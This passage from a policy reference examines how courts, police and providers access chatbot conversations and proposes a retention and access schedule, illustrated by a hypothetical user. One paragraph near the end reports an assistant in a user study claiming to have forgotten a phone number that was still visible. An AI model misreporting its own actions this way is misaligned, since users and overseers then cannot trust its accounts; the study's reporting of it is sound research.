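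The first known federal warrant to OpenAI, unsealed in Maine in autumn 2025, falls between an ordinary warrant and a reverse one. Suarez and Mieczkowski call it targeted, while Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* describes it as a reverse search to identify an unknown user. Both are partly right, because federal agents were looking for one particular person on the dark web but knew him only by his online activity. He had told an undercover agent about some prompts he had used, so the agents asked OpenAI whose account the prompts came from.

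OpenAI's policy says that a request must "unambiguously identify" the accounts concerned. Stanford CIS (2025) asked how the company would apply this to a warrant that matches many users, and how far back it can search. OpenAI partly answered in the copyright case, when it told the court that it compresses old conversations and would have to decompress billions of them to find every mention of "The New York Times". Searching years of chats would therefore take a lot of processing, but it is possible.

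Safety labels could make it much easier for police to identify users by what they discussed. If a provider stores a classifier's label with the account number, it can list everyone with that label without reading any conversations. If staff created a label to find suicidal users, police could use it to find them too. This is a strong reason to keep such labels only briefly and to avoid creating any for religion.

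### What *Chatrie* changed

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, after approaching it from beside a church. The police got a geofence warrant ordering Google to provide anonymised location data for every phone within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. They narrowed the list in stages until Google named three users. One was Okello Chatrie, who was convicted. The other two apparently had nothing to do with the crime, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

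On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States*, by six votes to three, that police had conducted a search under the Constitution's Fourth Amendment when they obtained location records from Google. The government had invoked the "third-party doctrine", under which people lose their constitutional protection for information they give to a company. The Court refused to apply it because people share their location with Google simply by using a service on their phones. It compared location records to emails, documents and other material that "a user reasonably views as his own".

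That description fits Marta's conversation better than it fits a list of map coordinates. The ruling also makes it harder, at least for the police, to argue that chatbot users give up their privacy voluntarily. It does not overturn Stein's order, since the Fourth Amendment restricts the government and the Times is a private litigant.

But *Chatrie* is about location, so Suarez and Mieczkowski advise lawyers to combine it with *Warshak*, which protects the content of messages. The Court left lower courts to decide whether the warrant in *Chatrie* was valid, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* explains. A reverse-prompt demand therefore very probably needs a warrant now, but nobody knows how narrow the warrant has to be. An appeals court covering Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled in 2024 that geofence warrants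 are unconstitutional general warrants. The supreme courts of Colorado and Pennsylvania disagree about whether people have any right to privacy in their internet searches, according to NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers. NACDL argues that prompts deserve the same protection as searches.

The Colorado case, *People v. Seymour* (2023), is also the best argument for reverse warrants. Someone had set fire to a house in Denver and killed five members of a family, and the police had run out of leads. They asked Google who had searched for the address in the two weeks before the fire. Google found eight accounts, which led the police to three teenagers. The court held that a warrant for search histories needs "scrupulous exactitude" because searching is a form of expression, but it let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

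### A question about doctrine as a search term

Few people had a reason to look up that address, so the search produced a short list that was likely to include the culprits. Many people ask questions about faith, so a search for one of those questions could produce a long list of mostly innocent people. Suppose an arsonist burns down a church and leaves a note about eternal punishment, and the police ask a provider for everyone who asked about hell that month. If 50,000 people did, and the arsonist is one of them, any given person on the list has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being guilty. The rest would be worried believers, students, novelists and preachers.

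Those people would be harmed even if the police never contacted them, because the state would learn from the list what they had been thinking about God. Under human rights law, nobody can be compelled to reveal such thoughts. In a country where leaving a religion is a crime, the police would not need an arson to justify searching for people who have lost their faith, because everyone on the list would already be a suspect.

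The wording of the demand greatly affects whose chats it reaches. A search for a long, exact sentence from Marta's first message would probably match only her, making it narrower than most keyword searches. But a language model can also search by meaning. A warrant for everyone who "expressed doubts about Catholic teaching" would match people whose messages had no words in common, and who was on the list would depend on how the model interpreted those messages. Suarez and Mieczkowski think the strongest challenge to a demand for chats may rest on the First Amendment, which protects speech and religion, as much as on the Fourth.

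### *Heppner* and *Warner*

Courts can also get conversations from the person who wrote them. Christakis notes that an opponent can demand someone's chats in a divorce, a business dispute or a quarrel with an employer. Whether the person must hand them over depends on the privileges described earlier, and two American rulings from February 2026 reached different results.

Bradley Heppner, a former chief executive facing charges of securities fraud, used Claude to analyse his legal position. Prosecutors obtained 31 documents from these sessions, as JD Supra's *The Bot in the Witness Box* recounts. His lawyers claimed that the documents were protected by attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice, and by the work-product rule, which covers material prepared for a legal case. Judge Jed Rakoff rejected both claims. Privilege didn't apply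 because Claude is not a lawyer and the conversations weren't confidential, since Anthropic's terms allowed the company to disclose what users typed. The documents weren't work product because Heppner's lawyers had not asked for them. Rakoff suggested that the result might have been different if they had.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan woman suing her former employer without a lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare her case. The company demanded records of her AI use. The magistrate judge denied the request, treating the records as work product. Disclosure to almost any outsider can destroy attorney-client privilege, but work product normally loses its protection only if it reaches the opponent or is likely to. The judge reasoned that typing into ChatGPT did not waive that protection, because the program is a tool and not a person.

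The facts explain some of the difference between the rulings. Warner represented herself, so she was preparing the case herself, while Heppner had lawyers and acted without them. The judges also seem to disagree about what a chatbot is. Rakoff treated using one as telling a secret to an outsider, while the Michigan judge treated it as closer to using a word processor.

Both judges were applying rules about preparing a legal case, so their rulings don't settle the legal status of spiritual or therapeutic conversations. Neither view of the chatbot would help Marta, because she either told her secret to an outside company that had warned her it might share it, or used a tool whose records have no more protection than a diary. Conversations with an AI coach that a therapy company offers under a therapist's supervision would have a better claim to therapist privilege, but neither case involved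 one.

*Chatrie* concerns how the police get a conversation, not whether the conversation is privileged once they have a valid warrant.

### The position in Europe

European civil courts rarely order disclosure as broad as the newspapers won in Manhattan. A party usually has to identify the documents it wants. The Court of Justice also requires judges to apply the GDPR when they order a company to produce records about other people. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (C-268/21, 2023), a dispute over a building contract, one side wanted the other's electronic staff register to check the hours worked. The Court held that the judge must weigh the workers' interests and consider whether less data, or data with the names replaced, would be enough. Stein did not think American law obliged Wang to choose the less intrusive option, but a European judge would at least have had to examine OpenAI's proposal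 to produce only the matching chats.

The GDPR has an exception for legal claims, however, so the same everyday disputes can expose a user's chats in Europe too. The GDPR is stricter about foreign courts. Under Article 48, an order from a court outside the EU is not enforceable on its own, and needs an international agreement or another ground for transferring the data. An American judge can therefore order an American provider with European users to keep a chat that a European regulator expects it to delete.

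European police gained a faster route on 18 August 2026, when the EU's e-Evidence Regulation began to apply. Authorities in one member state can now send an order directly to a provider in another, which usually has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. A judge or court must issue or approve any order for the content of messages, and the offence must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The regulation covers services that store or process data for their users, which probably includes chatbots. If prosecutors in Marta's country were investigating the missing 900 euros, and embezzlement there carried a long enough maximum sentence, they could ask a provider in Ireland for the conversation.

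## Proposed rules for keeping and opening these conversations

Courts, police and blackmailers can obtain only what a provider still holds. Deleting Marta's conversation early would leave them less to find, but it would also leave less for a reviewer who wanted to know whether the chatbot had failed her. Most people who have proposed rules for these records have focused on one side of this tradeoff.

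### What others have proposed

In March 2026 Christakis made ten recommendations, mostly to providers. He wants people to be able to keep their full chat history without agreeing to training, and he wants the storage period to be the same whether or not they agree. He also wants providers to offer separate controls for training, product analytics and safety, instead of one "help improve" switch for all three. He recommends that they tell users in the interface that people may read their chats, and explain which teams and vendors see readable text. His Sealed Mode would add strict storage limits for health conversations, though he doesn't specify a number of days. In June he made nineteen more recommendations, some of them for courts and legislators. He argued that users need both good policy, including the everyday decisions of product and security teams, and technical designs that provide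 assurance policy can't.

In a 2025 interview study, Kwesi and colleagues proposed short-term storage as the default for all chat logs, with longer storage for users who ask for it. Most of their interviewees had never changed a default setting, even when doing so would have eased their worries. A rule that relies on people in distress to find the right setting will therefore protect few people. Kwesi and colleagues also suggested that the law require outside audits of data handling at companies whose products are likely to receive the kind of information people tell doctors.

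*When your AI knows you better than anyone*, an essay on the OECD's site, gives three months as an example of how long to keep conversations before automatic deletion, but offers no argument for that number. Its more developed suggestion is that providers should publish how often their staff open conversation histories, and how many outside requests they receive and comply with.

In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 American users who had told an AI something and later wanted it forgotten. Some had shared more than they intended while distressed, drunk or short of sleep. The researchers sorted the incidents into 15 categories, including health and ideological beliefs as well as shame, low self-esteem and traumatic experiences. Marta's remorse over the 900 euros would fit easily into this list, though it may have no special protection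 under the GDPR.

Xu and colleagues then built a program called FENCE, which lets users choose which categories of conversation to protect. It keeps conversations in those categories out of the assistant's memory and deletes them after 24 hours, or after three days or a week if the user prefers. In a test with 15 people, only three found the conventional memory controls without help, and 12 rated FENCE's behaviour as easier to understand. The group was small, and everyone in it had already wanted an AI to forget something. The researchers also excluded training, staff access and breaches of the provider's systems from the study. The 24-hour limit is a good rule for what an assistant should remember about someone, but they did not consider what a safety reviewer might need the following week.

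Three of these proposals favour deletion by default, while Christakis would let people keep ordinary history and reserve the strict limits for sealed conversations. The proposals also differ on which conversations to protect. Kwesi and colleagues and the OECD essay would apply one rule to every chat, whereas Christakis would protect a special section and Xu and colleagues would protect subjects the user has picked. All four would let someone other than the provider check what happens.

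None of this deals much with danger to other people, which the Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911*, named after the American crisis line and emergency number, does cover. Under its framework, providers would refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence after human review, and would use discretion in less clear cases. They would have to publish an escalation policy and follow it, but would have no general duty to monitor users. A reviewer can't judge whether a threat is credible without reading the conversation, so this framework is hard to combine with a design that prevents anyone from reading it.

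### Why the number of days matters

If conversations arrive at a steady rate and the provider deletes them on time, the number it holds is simple to calculate:

records held = daily inflow × days kept

Suppose people have a million sensitive conversations a day with one provider. If the provider keeps each conversation for 30 days, it holds 30 million at a time. If it keeps them for three months, it holds about 90 million, and if it keeps them for two years, 730 million. Someone who copies the database once takes everything in it, so the two-year policy exposes about 24 times as many conversations as the 30-day one.

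Short retention helps less against an intruder who stays. One who goes unnoticed for 60 days also gets the 60 million conversations that arrive in that time, for a total of 90 million under the 30-day policy and 790 million under the two-year one. The ratio between the two totals is still large, but it has shrunk to about nine.

By the same formula, a provider can keep a few records for a long time without adding much to the total. If reviewers set aside 1,000 difficult cases from the million conversations each day and keep them for a year, they add 365,000 records to the 30 million, or about 1%. Keeping every conversation for a year would bring the total to 365 million.

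A court can override these limits on how long conversations are kept. The 2025 order in the newspapers' case, which lasted 136 days, required OpenAI to keep newly deleted chats. An order of that length would raise the hypothetical provider's total from 30 million stored conversations to 166 million.

### A schedule

The schedule below is this reference's own proposal. It is meant for general chatbots whose provider can read the conversations, and applies to every copy, including de-identified copies made for training. The retention periods are upper limits. In the EU, a provider would still need an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR to hold sensitive text for even one day. J marks numbers based on judgement.

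| Record | Purpose | Retention period | Who may open it, and on what trigger | What the user is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | Let the user return to them; check the quality of replies | 30 days after the last message (J), or 3 days after the user deletes them (J). Longer if the user saves them, under a key that only the user holds | The user. Trained reviewers, without the user's name, if the user has agreed to quality review | The periods, next to the message box; any review, after it happens |
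| Flagged conversations | Respond to danger; recheck difficult decisions | The ordinary period if a reviewer dismisses the flag or nobody reviews it. Otherwise 12 months (J), and only for the messages that bear on the decision | Safety reviewers, if software detects an immediate risk to life, a planned attack, or suicidal messages on three separate days (J). A second person approves any opening under the user's name, except in an emergency | That someone opened it, when and why, within 30 days (J) unless notice is unsafe |
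| Safety scores | Trigger help in the chat; test the classifier | The same as the text they describe | Software, and reviewers who may already open the text | What the software looks for; the user's own scores on request |
| Aggregate statistics | Follow faults over the years; meet reporting laws | No limit, provided they are anonymous | Anyone, since the provider publishes them | The published figures |
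| Access logs | Find misuse by staff; let users learn who looked | 5 years (J) | Privacy staff who do no reviewing, and outside auditors, after an alert or complaint and in routine checks | The date, the purpose and the type of employee for each access |
| Records under legal hold | Preserve evidence | Until the hold ends, then up to 30 days (J). Lawyers check every 90 days whether it is still needed (J) | The provider's legal staff; outsiders only as a court or the law requires | That deletion is suspended, and any planned disclosure, unless the law forbids telling them |

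Keeping ordinary conversations for 30 days gives reviewers a few weeks to grade replies and engineers time to reproduce a fault. Software can also detect some problems that develop over several conversations, which it would miss with a 24-hour limit. No study shows that 30 days is better than 20 or 45. Keeping deleted conversations for three more days follows Google's 72-hour period for temporary chats. Backups usually last longer, so the provider would encrypt each conversation with a separate key and destroy that key on the third day, making any remaining copies unreadable.

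Many people like keeping years of conversation history, and Christakis is right that they shouldn't have to give it up to have privacy. Under the schedule, a user can save any conversation. After 30 days the provider keeps only a copy it can't decrypt, and the user's phone or computer holds the key. But someone who loses both the device and the recovery code also loses the conversations.

The twelve-month period for keeping flagged conversations is based on the Tumbler Ridge case. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) reports that the attack came eight months after OpenAI's systems had flagged the user several times. Twelve months covers that gap and gives reviewers time to reread a difficult case after the company changes its criteria. However, one case is weak evidence for a specific period, and a provider that revised its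 criteria every quarter could manage with six months.

The proposed rules include a trigger for repeated suicidal messages because of cases like Adam Raine's, in which software allegedly flagged hundreds of messages. The reviewer would check whether the chatbot is making things worse, which usually doesn't require the user's name.

**Safety scores.** A safety score is deleted with the conversation text, because nobody can check the score without it. A score kept longer would be an unexplained mark against someone's account. Monthly totals are enough for following trends.

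Providers can keep aggregate statistics indefinitely if they reveal nothing about any individual, and providers are increasingly required to produce them. Most American laws that require chatbots to have a suicide protocol also require operators to report their total crisis referrals, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*. The accuracy of these totals depends on how well the chatbot detects risk. In one test the organisation describes, a user wondered about death without mentioning a method or time, and the chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources, so a person like that would not be counted.

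Providers should keep access logs for five years. That would have been long enough for the nurse in *I v. Finland* to find out who had opened her medical records, but the three-year minimum in the EU's new rules for health records would not. Because the entries are kept for so long, they should record the purpose of each access only as a neutral code, and the provider should store the key to those codes separately.

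Legal holds on these conversations should be checked every 90 days to confirm they are still needed. Nobody knows in advance how long a lawsuit will last, and without a regular check, a hold can easily stay in place after the case ends. The 90-day interval comes from American preservation requests.

### Whether to sort conversations by belief

The schedule has no separate row for conversations about religion, although they are among the ones it is meant to protect. The provider would have to label these conversations to treat them differently, and the labels would create a list of people's beliefs that police could demand or an intruder could steal.

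The list would also be very inaccurate. Xu and colleagues asked four models whether each of 1,300 messages belonged to each of 15 categories. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found 94% of the matches that human coders had agreed on, but about a third of the matches it reported were wrong. These figures imply that it wrongly labelled about 5.6% of the messages that didn't belong to a given category.

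In the test, roughly one decision in ten was a true match. Religion is much rarer in real use, at perhaps 1% of messages. In a million messages, the model would correctly label about 9,400 as religious and wrongly label about 55,000, so some 85% of the labels would be false. The error rates used here are averages over all 15 categories, and the test contained unusually many sensitive messages that are easy to confuse. The real share of false labels could well be lower for these reasons, but that would not help the people who are wrongly labeled.

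Deleting the labels afterwards would not fully solve the problem, because the retention period can also reveal a conversation's topic. If a provider deleted conversations about faith after one day and all others after 30, anyone who could see the gaps in an account's history could guess what had been there. Similarly, opening a sealed section called "Health & Wellbeing" reveals to the provider what the user wants to talk about, though a neutral name would reveal less.

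Sorting conversations by subject is less harmful when the software keeps no list of the results. In August 2026, as Xu and colleagues describe, Anthropic introduced a setting that keeps religious beliefs, health and several other subjects out of Claude's memory. Software has to recognise a religious statement in order to leave it out, but it can discard that result immediately. FENCE adds further protection by running its classifier on a local computer. The model it uses, Qwen3.5-9B, found 82% of the matches, so it would miss some sensitive conversations. A user who wants extra protection for one subject, on top of a strict rule for everything else, could reasonably accept that.

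Applying one strict rule to every conversation means that people who talk to chatbots about spreadsheets, and would happily let the company keep everything, have to press "save". That seems a reasonable inconvenience, because nobody then has to decide which of other people's conversations are about God.

### Whether two people should approve access

A second approval makes it harder for employees to look up people they know. Under the schedule, an investigator needs approval from a colleague on another team to search for a user by name or email address, or to open a conversation with the name attached. The colleague sees the reason for the request and the safety score, but not the text of the conversation. A reviewer who receives random conversations without names doesn't need approval for each one.

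Christakis suggests "just-in-time access" for sealed conversations, which gives an employee permission for one task and removes it when the task ends. The same rule would suit all named conversations. An investigator who opened an account on Monday to assess a threat shouldn't still be able to open it on Friday if the assessment is finished.

The second approval would need few staff. If 1,000 named requests a day took two minutes each, they would take about 33 hours of work, or five people. A bigger problem is that people who approve requests all day soon stop reading them. Auditors can watch for this without seeing any conversation. Someone who has approved 5,000 requests in a row without refusing or questioning one is probably not reading them.

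In an emergency, a reviewer could bypass the usual access rules, as hospital staff do under "break the glass" procedures, but a second person would have to examine the access within a day. If a provider found that most of the conversations it opened were recorded as emergencies, it would have to check whether staff were using the exception to avoid the usual rules.

### When telling the user is unsafe

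According to Xu and colleagues, the people users want protection from include friends and others who get into their accounts. A violent partner could see a message such as "our safety team read your conversation about suicide" before the user does. The notice should therefore appear only inside the account after a fresh login, and no email or pop-up should mention its subject. Users who have reason to fear the people around them should be able to turn these notices off.

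Providers sometimes need to delay the notice, too. If OpenAI had told Darren Zhou that it was reading his plans to kill his former girlfriend, he could have acted sooner or disappeared. A person in crisis may also be upset by the notice and stop writing to the only thing offering her a helpline. In such cases, a reviewer could postpone the notice by recording the reason and getting a second person to agree. The delay should end after 90 days unless they renew it, though this limit is also a judgement. Courts can also forbid a provider to tell someone about a police demand, in which case the provider should send the notice when the ban expires.

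A provider can notify a user that their conversation was reviewed without the reviewer learning who the user is. If the provider has replaced the account number with a code instead of deleting it, the software that holds the key linking the two can send the notice automatically.

### How outsiders can check without reading the chats

Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* recommends that American states hold chatbot companies to account through independent audits and enforcement by state attorneys general. An auditor who read thousands of real confessions would violate the privacy the audit is meant to protect. But most of the schedule concerns dates, counts and permissions, which an auditor can check without reading the conversations.

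The quickest check uses the stock formula. If a provider reports a million new conversations a day and deletes them after 30 days, its main store should contain no more than about 30 million. An auditor who counts 45 million knows that something is wrong, and a table of records by age would show where the excess is. The count would miss any second copy that the provider hasn't disclosed.

Auditors can plant invented conversations to check for hidden copies. They open accounts under false names, write messages containing unusual phrases, delete some and let others expire, and later search the provider's systems and backups for the phrases. If the provider fails to delete a random 1% of conversations, the chance that at least one of 300 planted conversations survives is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The method works only if the provider can't recognise the auditors' accounts and delete their conversations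 more carefully than other users'.

Auditors would check access by matching each opening in the access log to an assignment or an approval. The log must be what Christakis calls an immutable audit log, which staff can add to but not alter. Auditors can also read the source code that carries out the deletions, much as NCC Group did for WhatsApp's message summaries.

Users need their own evidence that their data has been deleted. One participant in the FENCE study asked the assistant to forget a phone number. The assistant confirmed that it had, but the number was still visible in the chat, and the participant said, "I don't believe it." Xu and colleagues conclude that proof of deletion should come from the system's records, because a model's account of its own behaviour can be plausible and false. A provider could add a short entry to each user's account showing what it deleted and when, without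 giving the conversation's topic.

Christakis describes several ways to organise such checks. A company can declare that it complies, which is fast but hard to verify. Industry bodies can write a technical standard, which takes time and may become rigid. Data protection authorities can certify services through the existing procedure in Articles 42 and 43 of the GDPR. Certification would be the most credible, but providers change their products so often that a certificate could soon be out of date. Combining yearly certification with unannounced planted conversations would partly solve this problem.

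Auditors can't use this method to check whether reviewers make good decisions. They could give the reviewers invented cases and compare the answers, or read real conversations whose users have agreed to it, but neither would fully represent the cases that matter most.

### Marta's conversation under the schedule

Suppose first that Marta is in no immediate danger. At 2:14 the software detects her mention of suicide and shows her a helpline. She describes no plan and has not written anything similar on other days, so no employee opens the conversation. She deletes it on the eleventh day, and by the fourteenth the provider has destroyed the key to the text and the score. The helpline display is still counted in the monthly total. If the police ask for the conversation on the twentieth day because of the missing 900 euros, the provider has nothing to give them. If they had sent a valid preservation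 request on the tenth day, the provider would still have the text and would have to tell her so unless the law forbade it.

This depends on the software detecting a remark near the end of a long message about God and parish accounts. If it classified the remark as religious reflection, Marta would see no helpline. The provider would not learn of the mistake from its statistics, but it might if she had agreed to quality review. A reviewer in another country would then read her conversation with her name and the parish's name removed, and she would get a notice that someone had read it. The record of that access would be kept for five years.

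Now suppose that at 2:45 she writes that she has taken an overdose, and then stops answering. The software alerts a reviewer on duty, who opens the conversation at 2:47 without waiting for approval. He tells the emergency services about the overdose and gives them her name, contact details and approximate location. He doesn't mention her faith or the theft, because the ambulance crew doesn't need to know about either. By the following night a second person has checked that the access was justified.

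The reviewer marks the few messages on which he based his decision. Under the schedule, the provider could keep those for 12 months to check whether it responded well, but would have to erase the rest when she deletes the conversation. In the EU, though, the Article 9 exception for someone who can't consent stops applying once she can, so the provider would have to ask her permission to keep even those messages and delete them if she refused, unless it needed them for an actual legal claim. The provider waits to notify her until she is likely to be out of hospital, then tells her that an employee read her conversation at 2:47 and what he passed on.

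### Objections from the three positions

A bereaved parent could object that the schedule destroys evidence before the family knows to look for it. In Adam Raine's case, the repeated flags would have sent the conversations to a reviewer under these rules, and the reviewer could have preserved the important messages for a year. The user's own copy can also serve as evidence. Waldvogel's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* describes a Washington Post review that found a dozen court cases citing chatbot transcripts over two years. Many of the transcripts came from users' devices. A provider could let people name someone who may open their saved conversations after they die. The OECD essay calls on lawmakers to settle the question of access after death.

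That doesn't answer the whole objection. If a teenager saves nothing and the software never flags him, his parents may never learn what the chatbot told him. Keeping everyone's conversations for two years would preserve that evidence, but it would add 700 million records in the example above. The schedule favours the people in those records, and a parent in that position could reasonably think it's wrong.

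Defenders of confidentiality make the opposite complaint, that under the schedule a stranger may still read a confession its author never agreed to share, because a program flagged it. They think the twelve months make this worse. The best answer is to limit what the provider may do with what it reads, as the Catholic Church does with its priests. A reviewer who opens a conversation because of a suicide risk should not be able to report an old theft, and the company should not be able to use the user's loss of faith for advertising or profiling. An absolute ban on reading would protect Marta better, but it would also have left Zhou's former girlfriend without a warning, and her safety outweighs his claim to secrecy.

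Engineers who favour sealed designs could rightly object that every period in the table is a promise, which a careless company can break and a judge can suspend. Outside audits only make a broken promise easier to discover. Christakis and Swire distinguish between chatbots inside encrypted messaging apps and standalone services such as ChatGPT or Claude. Users of an encrypted app expect that the company can't read what they write, so a chatbot there should be sealed by default, and most of the table would not apply to it. Standalone services have made no such commitment. They should offer a sealed mode, under a neutral name, to anyone who wants it, and follow the schedule for all other conversations.

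People who plan violence could choose the sealed mode too. Van Rootselaar and Zhou both wrote about violence in chats that OpenAI could read, so some people evidently don't try to hide it. Nobody knows how many of them would use a sealed mode if every chatbot offered one.
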